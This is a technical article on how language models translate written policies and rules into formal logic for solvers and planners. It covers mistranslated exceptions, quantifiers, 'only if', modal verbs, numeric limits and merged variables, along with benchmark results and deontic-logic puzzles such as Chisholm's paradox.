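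Telling a model to look for exceptions can also cause new errors. When Simpson and colleagues added instructions to consider each exemption separately, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 4 of the 68 spacecraft applicants, down from 7, but wrongly accepted 20, up from none. They were testing how models apply rules, so the numbers may not carry over to translation. A translator that invents exceptions would cause fewer false conflicts but let more violations go unnoticed.

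### Amazon's leave-eligibility example

A guard on the general rule is only half of the repair, as an example in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* shows. It concerns two rules about leave:

- Rule A: `(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)`
- Rule B: `(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))`

AWS points out that the rules contradict each other for a full-time employee with three months' service. Taken alone, however, they are satisfiable. Write F for full-time, E for eligible and m for months of service:

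A: F → E
B: m ≤ 6 → ¬E, which is equivalent to E → m > 6
Together: F → m > 6

The two rules therefore imply that no full-time employee has been with the company for six months or less. A solver finds no contradiction until someone supplies facts about such an employee. Until then, if a chatbot told a full-time employee whose length of service was unknown "you have worked here for more than six months", the solver could prove this absurd conclusion from A and B.

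According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service gives one of several results for each answer. VALID means the rules prove the answer, and INVALID means they refute it. SATISFIABLE means the answer could be true or false depending on conditions it doesn't mention. IMPOSSIBLE means the stated facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict with each other.

To remove the conflict, AWS suggests merging A and B into a single rule, called M here:

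`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 6)) eligibleForLeave)`

The table applies AWS's definitions to three possible answers about employees with three months' service. It also includes two alternatives to the merged rule.

| Rules in force | "This full-time employee is eligible" | "This full-time employee is not eligible" | "This part-time employee is eligible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | IMPOSSIBLE | IMPOSSIBLE | INVALID |
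| M alone | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| M and B | INVALID | VALID | INVALID |
| A, with B limited to part-time staff | VALID | INVALID | INVALID |

The merged rule removes the contradiction, but it only states who is eligible, so nothing in the policy now denies leave to a new employee. It also drops the denial of leave to part-time staff, which had never conflicted with another rule. For answers rated SATISFIABLE, AWS suggests adding the missing conditions, asking the user, or giving the answer with a caveat. A chatbot could tell a new employee that they are eligible, with a note that the answer may be incomplete. An agent that may do anything its rules don't forbid could grant the leave.

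Keeping both B and M avoids this. M is rule A with a guard, B covers the exceptional case, and no employee falls under both. AWS recommends a similar denial on the same page, for a parental-leave policy that should require 12 months' service: `(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12)) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`. That rule covers only full-time staff, so a six-month version would still leave new part-time employees undecided.

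The last row of the table is equally consistent, but it applies the waiting period only to part-time staff and makes full-time employees eligible from their first day. AWS doesn't provide a written policy for the example, so we can't tell from logic alone which rule should have the guard. If the handbook reads "full-time employees are eligible after six months", the original conflict was spurious, and M and B together are the right repair. If it contains two separate sentences and doesn't indicate which prevails, its authors have to decide.

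### How often models recover exceptions

NormBench measures how well models find exceptions and attach them to the right rules. Of its 1,790 distinct provisions, 1,524 come from Chinese statutes, local policies and judicial interpretations, and 266 come from US tax law, EU data protection law and corporate policies. It also includes 500 official English translations of provisions in the Chinese group, for a total of 2,290. Chen and colleagues favoured provisions with explicit exceptions, particularly nested or overlapping ones, so the set is probably harder than an ordinary company policy.

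For each provision, the model must produce a tree whose parts all point to words in the text. It splits a long provision into smaller units, then writes one or more branches for each unit. A branch contains the words that create the norm, a label such as "obligation" or "prohibition", the conditions joined by "and" or "or", and the consequences. For R1, one branch would mark "must not leave" as a prohibition and exclude the case where "the customer asks for a copy". A second branch would permit the records to leave in that case.

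A language model drafted the reference trees, and six annotators with legal training corrected them. In a check of 200 drafts, only 80 (40%) needed no structural changes, and the share was 25% for units with nested exceptions. The task was also hard for people. When two annotators worked independently on complex units, their arrangements of the exceptions matched exactly in 65.9% of cases, rising to 86.8% after they reconciled their differences. Annotators marked 198 cases (8.6%) as ambiguous, mostly because the text left unclear how overlapping rules relate.

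To score a model's tree, a program breaks both that tree and the reference tree into labelled links, such as the link between a ban and its exception. The attachment score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's links that are correct and R is the share of the reference links that the model found. A separate score is the share of exceptions the model found, averaged over the units that have exceptions.

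| Model | Exceptions found | Attachment, no exception | Attachment, one exception | Attachment, nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Gemini 3 Pro found 55% of the exceptions, Qwen3-235B 49% and GLM-4.7 47%. Three models specialized in law each found 29% or less. Chen and colleagues also report a recovery score averaged over all units, including those without exceptions, but it is of little use because a simple heuristic scored 84% on it and only 1% on the units that had exceptions.

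These scores don't measure how often false conflicts occur, because NormBench doesn't run the translated rules through a solver. A missing exception makes a task infeasible only if the exception belonged to an obligation or a ban and the facts of the task trigger it. Formatting also lowers the scores, because the general-purpose models returned a tree for only 75% to 84% of the provisions, and invalid trees scored zero on structure.

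The attachment scores are low even for rules without exceptions, because a link counts only if the model has also picked out the right words. GPT-5.2's score of 0.22 on these rules therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood 78% of them. It scored 0.63 on a more forgiving measure of similarity between whole trees.

The decline from left to right is more informative because the scoring is the same in each column. GPT-5.2 lost less than a fifth of its score with a single exception but about two thirds with nested ones. Chen and colleagues report that nesting makes the task harder even among provisions of similar length. Models often got the outline of nested exceptions right but filled it with the wrong pieces of text, an error that a reader who only glanced at the structure could easily miss.

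The bilingual provisions show that phrasing can change which rule a model attaches an exception to. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Chinese and English, but its two trees for the same provision often had different structures, with an average agreement of only 0.38. In some mismatches, the English version made a closing exception look like an independent condition. In others, the English version reordered a list, and the model attached the exception to the nearest clause.

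All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores probably understate what can be done by current models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Vernie and Grabmair used. The split over the AI Act shows that newer models still disagree about where an exception belongs, at least when lawyers also disagree.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether writing out the exceptions helps a model apply a rule. They added a tree derived from the statute to the prompt for questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. On questions where an exception affected the answer, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 32.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 42.2% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. They recommend checking such trees and repairing or rejecting bad ones before any system acts on them.

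## Wrong quantifiers, limits, conditions and modal verbs

A model can change a rule's meaning by getting one word wrong, turning "some" into "every", "only if" into "if", or "may" into "must". This can happen even when the model keeps every clause, attaches each exception correctly and applies the rule to the right tools. Some of these errors only make a rule too strict or only make it too lenient, but many make it stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. The same error can then create a conflict for one customer and hide one for another.

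### Some manager, one manager, every manager

Suppose a company has four managers and ten requests waiting. Each request needs approval from at least one manager, and no manager may approve more than three. The managers can approve up to twelve requests between them, so they can approve all ten without breaking either rule. The table shows how different quantifiers change the first rule, where a(m, r) means "manager m approves request r".

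| Meaning | Formula | Approvals needed for ten requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request has some approver | ∀r ∃m a(m, r) | Ten, shared among the managers | Feasible |
| One manager approves them all | ∃m ∀r a(m, r) | Ten from one manager | Infeasible |
| Every manager approves each one | ∀r ∀m a(m, r) | Ten from each manager | Infeasible |
| At least one request has an approver | ∃r ∃m a(m, r) | One | Feasible |

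The two infeasible versions are stricter than the text, but they work for up to three requests, so a developer who tested the rules on two or three would not notice the problem. The version in the last row is too lenient. With thirteen requests, the company could not follow its own policy, but a single approval would still satisfy this formula.

A formula that requires one manager to approve every request isn't always a mistake. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) reports that English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows word order. In "each request needs some manager's approval", that is the feasible reading. If the policy said "a manager must approve every request", word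 order would favour one manager for all ten requests, but the company may well have meant any manager. The conflict would then depend on the reading, and someone should ask the company which it meant before changing the formula.

A model can translate the same sentence with different quantifiers in different runs. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports that "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated with "some" in one run and "all" in another. The same error in "someone must staff the desk" would require everyone to staff it.

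*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of quantifier errors, though for a different task. Models translated short explanations into logic so that a theorem prover could check whether a conclusion followed. The prover cannot check whether a quantifier matches the English, so the paper adds a step in which the model compares its quantifiers with world knowledge and corrects claims such as "all animals are mammals".

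People then examined a random sample of 100 translated theories for each model. Without the correction step, they found quantifier errors in 10% to 23% of cases for GPT-4o and 16% to 38% for DeepSeek-V3, depending on the dataset. The correction step lowered these rates by 4 to 10 percentage points, so most of the errors remained. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Removing the correction step hardly affected how many explanations the prover eventually accepted, and on one dataset the number rose slightly. This makes sense because a wrong "all" gives the prover a stronger premise. In a planner, the same error makes a rule harder to obey. The correction step would also need a different basis for norms, because the model can't tell from facts about the world whether a company wants one manager's approval or four. It would have to compare its quantifiers with the policy.

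### "Only if" read as "if"

"Refund only if there is a receipt" means refund → receipt. It forbids refunds without a receipt but never requires a refund. The reversed formula, receipt → refund, requires a refund whenever there is a receipt. If the shop also forbids refunds after thirty days, the reversed formula creates a spurious conflict whenever a customer brings a receipt after that deadline.

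| Customer | With the correct formula | With the reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt, day 10 | Refund optional | Refund required |
| Receipt, day 40 | Refund forbidden | Contradiction |
| No receipt, day 10 | Refund forbidden | Refund optional |
| No receipt, day 40 | Refund forbidden | Refund forbidden |

The second row is a spurious conflict. In the third row, the same error hides a real one. Suppose the shop must refund faulty goods, and a customer returns a faulty kettle on day 10 without a receipt. The written rules both require and forbid the refund, but the reversed formula allows it, so the solver finds no conflict. A model that writes "if and only if" doesn't hide the real conflict, because its formula includes the correct direction, but it still creates the spurious one on day 40.

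Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, saw models get the direction wrong repeatedly. They gave 15 software requirements to six models, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. One requirement allowed manual override of a control mode except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. GPT 5-mini wrote

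□((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○p)

where a means that automatic mode is on, e and h are the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted. If e or h is true, the left side is false and the whole formula is true whatever happens to p. The formula therefore never rules out override in the situations where the text forbids it. If another rule required override under condition e, the solver would miss the conflict.

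A translation can also drop the word "only". An Australian telecommunications code says that a supplier must only close a complaint with the customer's consent or after following certain clauses. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) shows a translation that lists when the supplier may close a complaint but omits the general ban on closing it. A solver that allows whatever the rules don't forbid would then let the supplier close any complaint.

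Kim and colleagues list reversed direction among other mistranslations, such as wrong quantifiers, connectives, negations, scope, predicates, entities and argument order. For example, if the shop's customers need a receipt *or* a card statement for a refund and the formula wrongly uses "and" as the connective, a customer with only one of them can't get a refund. Replacing "and" with "or" would instead hide a conflict. The list also includes invented axioms, missing premises and axioms that contradict each other.

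Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the formulas and a proof. In 124 cases the proof was valid but the answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the translation faithful in 95 of these cases and unfaithful in 29. Eleven of the unfaithful translations added common-sense facts that the problem did not state, four had a wrong quantifier and two had a reversed direction.

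These counts probably understate the problem. A formula that was too weak usually left the conclusion unproved, so the model answered "uncertain" and the case was not counted. Some correct answers may also have rested on wrong formulas. The judge had also missed an error in six of the 50 verdicts checked by hand.

One wrong symbol is easier to overlook when the sentence is long. Clark and Katz tested this by making single changes to correct formulas, such as swapping a quantifier or reversing an implication, and asking small models to judge the result. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas for short benchmark sentences, but only 49.9% for sentences with seven to ten predicates. Frontier models are much larger and should do better, but many policy sentences are at least as complicated.

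### "May" and "should" read as "must"

Suppose an airline's agent may offer a $50 voucher to any passenger whose flight is delayed, and the airline caps vouchers at $1,000 a day. If thirty passengers are delayed, the agent can follow both rules by offering vouchers to up to twenty of them. If the translation changes "may" to "must", the agent has to spend $1,500, and no plan satisfies both rules. Changing "must" to "may" hides a real conflict. If the airline has promised a voucher to each of the thirty passengers, it can't keep both the promise and the cap, but the solver won't detect this if the translation makes the vouchers optional.

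There is some evidence that models can avoid turning "may" into "must". An early version of Horner and colleagues' prompt produced a rule that required suppliers to close a complaint when the customer consented, although the text only permitted them to. They did not see the error again after improving the prompt. In a later comparison with rules written by experts, the models labelled every obligation, permission and ban correctly. That test covered only 22 short excerpts from one code, but the models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

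The rules' conditions caused more problems because they often contained too many elements, too few or the wrong ones. An extra condition makes a duty more lenient, because the duty applies less often. But adding one to a permission that serves as an exception to a ban makes the rules stricter.

"Should" may be harder, since policy writers use it both for firm instructions and for advice. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into sentences about everyday life, such as "I play with the boy's cars", using about 445 sentences per dataset. Models then classified each sentence as "deontic" (concerned with duty) or not. GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. On average, the models classified 79% of the sentences with "should" as deontic.

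People react to these words too, though less strongly. When 100 people rated sentences for obligation on a scale up to 5, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. The same change raised GPT-4o's average from 0.10 to 4.90.

The result is weaker evidence about translation than it first appears. A sentence containing "must" is arguably deontic, even if the duty it states is odd. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. Four worked examples and a request for reasoning also cut the average share of yes answers across six models from 88% to 28%. The study left out "may" because it usually expresses permission. Its main practical lesson is that a translation prompt ought to specify whether the company uses "should" for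 duties or for advice.

### Limits, units and deadlines

A limit mistranslated by a single day can make two compatible rules conflict. For example, an agent may have to keep each call recording for at least 30 days and delete it no later than day 30. If d is the day of deletion, the rules require d ≥ 30 and d ≤ 30, so the agent can obey both by deleting the recording on day 30. If the model writes d > 30 for the first rule, no permitted day is left. But if the policy had required keeping recordings for more than 30 days, the two rules would really conflict, and writing d ≥ 30 would hide the conflict.

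Mistranslated counts cause similar problems. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, give an example in which "exactly two" becomes "at most two". If exactly two managers must sign a large payment and only one is at work, the payment has to wait, but the mistranslated rule would let it through with one signature or none. Conversely, translating "at most two" as "exactly two" would block a payment that needed only one signature. The staffing requirement that made Sarkar's duty roster impossible to solve was also translated too strictly.

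A program can give the right answer even when one of its limits is wrong, because a limit affects the answer only in cases that reach it. Li and colleagues examined 6,292 optimization programs written by language models. Among the programs whose best value matched the reference, up to 31.1% still contained an error in the optimization model or the code, depending on which language model wrote them.

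Unit errors are usually much larger. Suppose refunds over $500 need a manager's approval and the database stores amounts in cents. If the model writes amount > 500 → approved, every refund over $5 needs a manager, and a $40 refund becomes infeasible when no manager is on duty. If the database stores dollars and the model writes 50,000, a $600 refund goes through without approval. A number that is too low also makes a spending cap stricter, but it makes a minimum payment more lenient. So a reviewer who finds a wrong number has to check its place in the formula to know whether the error makes the rule stricter or more lenient.

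*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often two translations of the same text disagree about numerical limits. Two models, or the same model twice, independently extracted limits such as a minimum age from 96 descriptions of clinical trials. When GPT-4.1-mini did both extractions, they directly contradicted each other for 26.4% of the 91 usable documents. The figure was 42.7% of 96 documents for a newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini.

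These figures are not error rates. Some disagreement was inevitable because Maji told one model to copy the limits literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. The definition of "direct contradiction" is also broad enough to include "age ≥ 18" against "age > 18", even though nearly every adult patient satisfies both. But a pair like this would leave the agent with no day on which it could delete the call recording.

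For deadlines, the model also has to decide when the clock starts. Take the rule "send a reminder within ten days, then leave the customer alone for five days". The quiet period starts when the agent sends the reminder:

∃t (t ≤ 10 ∧ remind(t) ∧ ∀u (t < u ≤ t + 5 → ¬contact(u)))

A model might count the five days from day 0 instead, which forbids contact on days 1 to 5. If another rule requires a phone call on day 3, the solver reports a conflict, although the agent could call on day 3 and send the reminder on day 4. If the reminder can't go out before day 10 and the call is due on day 12, the written rules do conflict, because the quiet period lasts until day 15, but the wrong formula allows the call.

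*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five ambiguous sentences with time conditions. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a reading that the authors had identified by hand. In most of the errors, it attached a requirement to avoid something to the wrong part of the sentence or the wrong time interval. Five sentences are too few to estimate an error rate.

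Leaving out "always" only makes a rule more lenient. Without the "always" operator (□), the mine pump's methane rule would apply only at the first step, which could hide a conflict with the high-water rule at any later step.

### Two concepts under one name

A formula can have the right structure and still fail because of its variables. Suppose a phone company must notify customers of price rises and must not send marketing to customers who have opted out. With separate variables, the rules are compatible:

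price_rise → notice
opted_out → ¬marketing

If the model uses one variable, `message`, for both notices and marketing, the solver finds a contradiction for every customer who has opted out and faces a price rise.

Merging can also hide a conflict. Suppose a large refund needs approval from a manager and from the finance team, and the model uses a single variable, approved, for both. If the refund is due today and finance is closed until tomorrow, the company can't follow its rules. The solver reports no conflict, because the manager's approval alone makes the variable true.

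Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often packed several conditions into one variable. When Horner and colleagues tried a natural remedy, showing models the names they had already used, the models reused more names, often where they didn't belong.

Splitting one concept into two variables causes the opposite problem. Some models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study used separate variables for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". Unless another formula makes these mutually exclusive, a solver can make both true at once, so a plan that depends on both will pass. Splitting can also make a task impossible. If a refund requires manager_ok but the approval tool sets manager_approved, no action will satisfy the rule.

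Published accuracy figures for temporal logic vary widely, partly because studies differ in how they handle names. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required formulas to use a given set of names. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got only 14.7% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%, mostly because they used the wrong names or invented new ones. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models choose their own names. On the first attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 75% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 81%. The models Newcomb and Ochoa tested are also newer, so names account for only part of the difference.

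Systems that prepare the text before translating it have done well on real aerospace requirements. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) uses a dictionary that gives each technical term a fixed variable, and templates that make the timing explicit. It reports 85% precision and 88% recall. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses a model to break each requirement into a tree and ordinary code to convert the tree into a formula. It reports 88.4% accuracy.

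None of these figures measures how many of the wrong formulas would create a conflict, but Newcomb and Ochoa's notes on their incorrect formulas, roughly a quarter of the 450, give some indication. They recorded 32 cases of missing content and 23 formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated, but only seven that implied something the requirement did not. Some of the missing content may have been exceptions, and omitting an exception makes a rule stricter. Even so, the models' errors on these 15 requirements probably hid more conflicts than they created.

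## Contradictions caused by the choice of logic

In the earlier examples, the mistranslated rules had correct formulas in the same logic, but sometimes no such formula exists. Each sentence then gets a translation that looks right on its own, but the translations contradict each other even though the original sentences don't. This happens most often with rules about what to do after someone has broken another rule.

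### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that Op means "p is obligatory". A ban on p is then O¬p, and a permission is ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives two axioms about duties:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p implies q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, so is q.
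- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Another rule makes every logical truth obligatory, mostly for technical convenience.

O is usually interpreted in terms of the possible worlds in which nobody violates a duty. There is always at least one such world, and Op is true if p holds in all of them. D follows because p and ¬p can't both hold in the same world. But since none of these worlds contain violations, this interpretation can't be used to distinguish a good response to a violation from a bad one.

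### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this weakness in 1963 with four sentences about a man named Jones. Let g mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and let t mean that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go: Og
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t
4. He doesn't go: ¬g

The sentences describe an ordinary situation, and each formula follows the wording closely. The contradiction takes four more lines:

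5. Og → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by D), which contradicts line 7

Moving the O in sentence 2 or 3 is an obvious response, but it loses a different property of the original, that no sentence follows from the others. The table shows every combination of O positions in these two sentences, with Og and ¬g unchanged.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Logical problem | Duty about telling |
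|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction | Tell and don't tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 | Tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 | Don't tell |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of the above | None |

In the second row, Jones has a duty to announce a visit he won't make. The formula for sentence 3 can't prevent this because it is true in every world where he goes, and those are the only acceptable worlds. For the same reason, Og also implies O(¬g → t), the opposite instruction.

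The third row gives the right answer about telling, but Og still applies, so Jones ought to go *and* not tell them, O(g ∧ ¬t). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the same oddity with a broken promise, where the formulas require someone to keep the promise and to apologize for not keeping it. A planner that tried to satisfy every duty at once would look for a plan that does both.

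Deontic logicians agree almost universally that standard deontic logic can't express sentence 3 faithfully. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) makes the fair point that the result is a paradox only for someone who assumes this logic is correct, and suggests calling it Chisholm's problem instead.

### Duties given a condition

A popular solution is an operator with two places, O(q/p), which means "given p, q is obligatory". Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, describe a version that ranks worlds from best to worst instead of only separating acceptable worlds from the rest. O(q/p) is then true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose the ranking for Jones is:

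1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

He goes in the best world overall, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, which gives O(t/g). In the best world where he stays at home, he does not tell them, which gives O(¬t/¬g). There is no contradiction, because the two duties about telling have different conditions. The sentences are also independent again. For example, swapping the last two worlds in the ranking makes sentence 3 false and leaves the others true.

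The solution doesn't settle when Jones may treat ¬g as given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Judith Decew's view that a condition must be settled, not just true, before the duty that depends on it takes effect. In a system by the logicians Carmo and Jones, someone's actual duty changes as soon as they decide to break a promise. The encyclopedia objects that this would make duties too easy to escape, since the person can still change their mind. The objection is stronger for a planner, which could decide to skip a duty and then plan around that decision. Only past events and other things the agent can't change should count as settled.

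### Planning after a violation

Most planners don't use an O operator at all. They treat each norm as a hard constraint that every plan must satisfy, which causes a similar problem in a simpler way. Suppose the company adds two rules to its policy on customer records:

- R4: The agent must never send a record to the wrong person.
- R5: If it does, it must tell the customer within three days.

A sentence-by-sentence translation gives:

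R4: ∀t ¬leak(t)
R5: ∀t (leak(t) → ∃s (t ≤ s ≤ t + 3 ∧ tell(s)))

On day 0 the agent sends a record to the wrong address. The starting facts then include leak(0), which contradicts R4 whatever the agent does next. The solver finds no permitted plan, not even the one the policy requires, which is to tell the customer on day 1. It also rejects every other task it checks against the same facts. R5 can never affect the result in this formalization, because it applies only after a leak, and a leak already makes the formulas contradictory.

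*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) explains that violating a norm makes a situation illegal but not logically impossible, so a norm differs from a constraint such as "a record can't be in two places". Governatori notes that a duty that applies only when "A never happens, and A happens" never takes effect, because that condition is always false.

Suspending R4 would remove the contradiction but would also allow the agent to leak more records. A better formula applies the ban only from the current day n onwards:

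∀t (t ≥ n → ¬leak(t))

On day 1, this formula and R5 together let the agent tell the customer on day 1, 2 or 3, and they still forbid another leak. This repairs R4 without relaxing it, since R4 was always just a guide to what the agent should do next.

An ongoing violation needs a different treatment. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a known variant of Chisholm's example in which there should be no dog, there should be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there is a dog. If removing the dog takes a day, a ban that starts today still excludes every plan. The formula can instead mark the violation, dog(t) → violation(t), and the planner can look for the plan with the fewest violations. The rule about the sign stays in force while the dog is there.

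Governatori's own remedy is a connective, written φ ⊗ ψ, for duties with a compensation. The formula is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. If φ is "no leak" and ψ is "tell the customer", a plan can still satisfy the formula after the first leak. But the formula is too lenient as a constraint on plans. A plan that leaks a record on purpose and then tells the customer satisfies it, and after one leak and one notification, the formula stays true however many leaks follow.

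Governatori also doubts that temporal logic can represent real norms at all, and supports this with an invented privacy act. The act lets an organization collect medical information only if it may collect personal information. He tries translating "permitted" as "happens at some point". Under this translation, an organization that collects personal information illegally satisfies the formula for having permission, and the next formula then requires it to collect medical information.

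Alechina and Dastani argue in reply, in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016), that the example discredits only the translation of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". R4 supports them, because its repair needed a different formula but no new logic. This helps anyone who runs a planner, since many existing tools use temporal logic.

### Violations are not exceptions

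When an agent violates R4 by leaking a record, R4 still applies and R5 adds another duty. R5 therefore should not be handled like an exception, which cancels a duty so that ignoring that duty is not wrong. A guard that switched R4 off when R5 applies would make R4 read "unless the agent leaks a record, it must not leak a record", which forbids nothing.

Gupta and colleagues come close to losing this distinction. They write norms in answer set programming, a language whose solvers list every world that is consistent with a program. Each duty becomes a constraint that lapses once a program establishes that someone has violated it. For Jones, their code is:

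```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

Here `-go` means that Jones definitely doesn't go, and `not go` means only that nothing shows he does. The first line excludes worlds in which he fails to go, unless something else establishes `-go`, as the last line does. The program yields the correct conclusion that he should tell his neighbours nothing.

Gupta and colleagues also remove the last line and let the solver choose what Jones does. The solver then accepts two worlds, one where he goes and tells them and one where he does neither. Because it treats both as equally acceptable, a planner using this code could leave Jones at home. Their longer example, about a borrowed car, is safer because the planner can't cancel a duty by choosing to ignore it. The duty to return the car lapses if the car is wrecked, and the noon deadline lapses if the borrower is ill.

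### Rules with priorities

Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions by ranking the rules, so the general rule needs no guard. A rule has the form r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c, where c can be an obligation [O], a ban [F] or a permission [P]. A separate priority relation, also called the superiority relation, determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. The original versions of R2 and R3, without their dates, would be:

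R2: ask ⇒ [O] send
R3: hold ⇒ [F] send
R3 > R2

To derive a duty, a program first finds a rule whose conditions are met. It must then show that each rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. If a customer asks for a copy and there is no legal hold, R3 doesn't apply, so the company must send it. During a hold, R3 defeats R2, so the company must not send it.

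If a model translates both rules correctly but omits the priority, neither rule defeats the other during a hold, so the program derives neither the duty nor the ban. That avoids a false conflict, but an agent that may do anything its rules don't forbid could send a record under legal hold. If the model reverses the priority, the agent must send it. Neither error produces a contradiction that would alert anyone.

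Priorities therefore need testing most, but the best-known experiments left them out. Horner and colleagues used this logic in their test on the Australian telecommunications code but omitted the priority relation because the excerpts seldom needed it. Experts had written 52 rules for the same text. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o produced 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. Those matches covered 69% of the experts' rules. Plain GPT-4o, given all the excerpts at once, produced a slightly higher share of matching rules (81%) but covered only 56% of the experts' rules.

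The text justified some of the unmatched rules, because the experts had overlooked a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into the same logic. Even after they agreed on a common list of terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning.

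One error in the telecoms experiment could cause a false conflict. In the rule about closing complaints, the models turned references to other clauses into conditions such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", but nothing in their translations of those clauses made the conditions true. Given the general ban, a complaint could then be closed only with the customer's consent.

### What happened when researchers switched logics

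Farjami and colleagues tested whether the choice of logic matters. They wrote 103 short arguments, 47 of them about medical ethics and the rest about topics such as common sense and permission. GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model translated each argument into a formal language, and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model revised the argument's explanation and tried again, up to three times.

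They compared ordinary first-order logic with standard deontic logic and two conditional logics, the ranked-worlds logic and Carmo and Jones's system. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, where 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%) ended in a valid proof. First-order logic did worst overall, though it was the best choice for common-sense arguments and led to the fewest syntax errors. The two conditional logics most often led to malformed formulas.

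The logic in which Chisholm's sentences contradict each other won because Farjami and colleagues counted successful proofs, not false contradictions. Its simplicity and useful built-in principles make proofs easier. In first-order logic, by contrast, "you must submit the assignment" implies "you may submit it" only if someone adds an axiom.

The revisions would also be risky in a company's policy. In one example, a severely confused patient refuses life-saving treatment. To complete the proof in Carmo and Jones's system, GPT-4o added that the duty to treat takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. That addition is sensible in an ethical argument, but a translator shouldn't invent priorities between a company's rules.

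### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

Chisholm's sentences are compatible, so a logic that finds a contradiction in them is wrong. It is less clear what a logic should do with duties that really can't all be fulfilled. Suppose the company means both R2 and R3, has ranked neither above the other, and receives a request during a long legal hold. In standard deontic logic:

1. O send (from R2)
2. O¬copy (from R3)
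3. Sending makes a copy, so not copying means not sending.
4. O¬send (from 2 and 3, by K and the assumption that line 3 holds in every acceptable world)
5. ¬O¬send (from 1, by D), which contradicts line 4

This is an instance of a general argument against genuine moral dilemmas, which are conflicts where neither duty overrides the other. Another argument uses the principles that people can do whatever they ought to do, and that someone with two duties ought to fulfil both together. The company would then have a duty to send the record without copying it, which is impossible.

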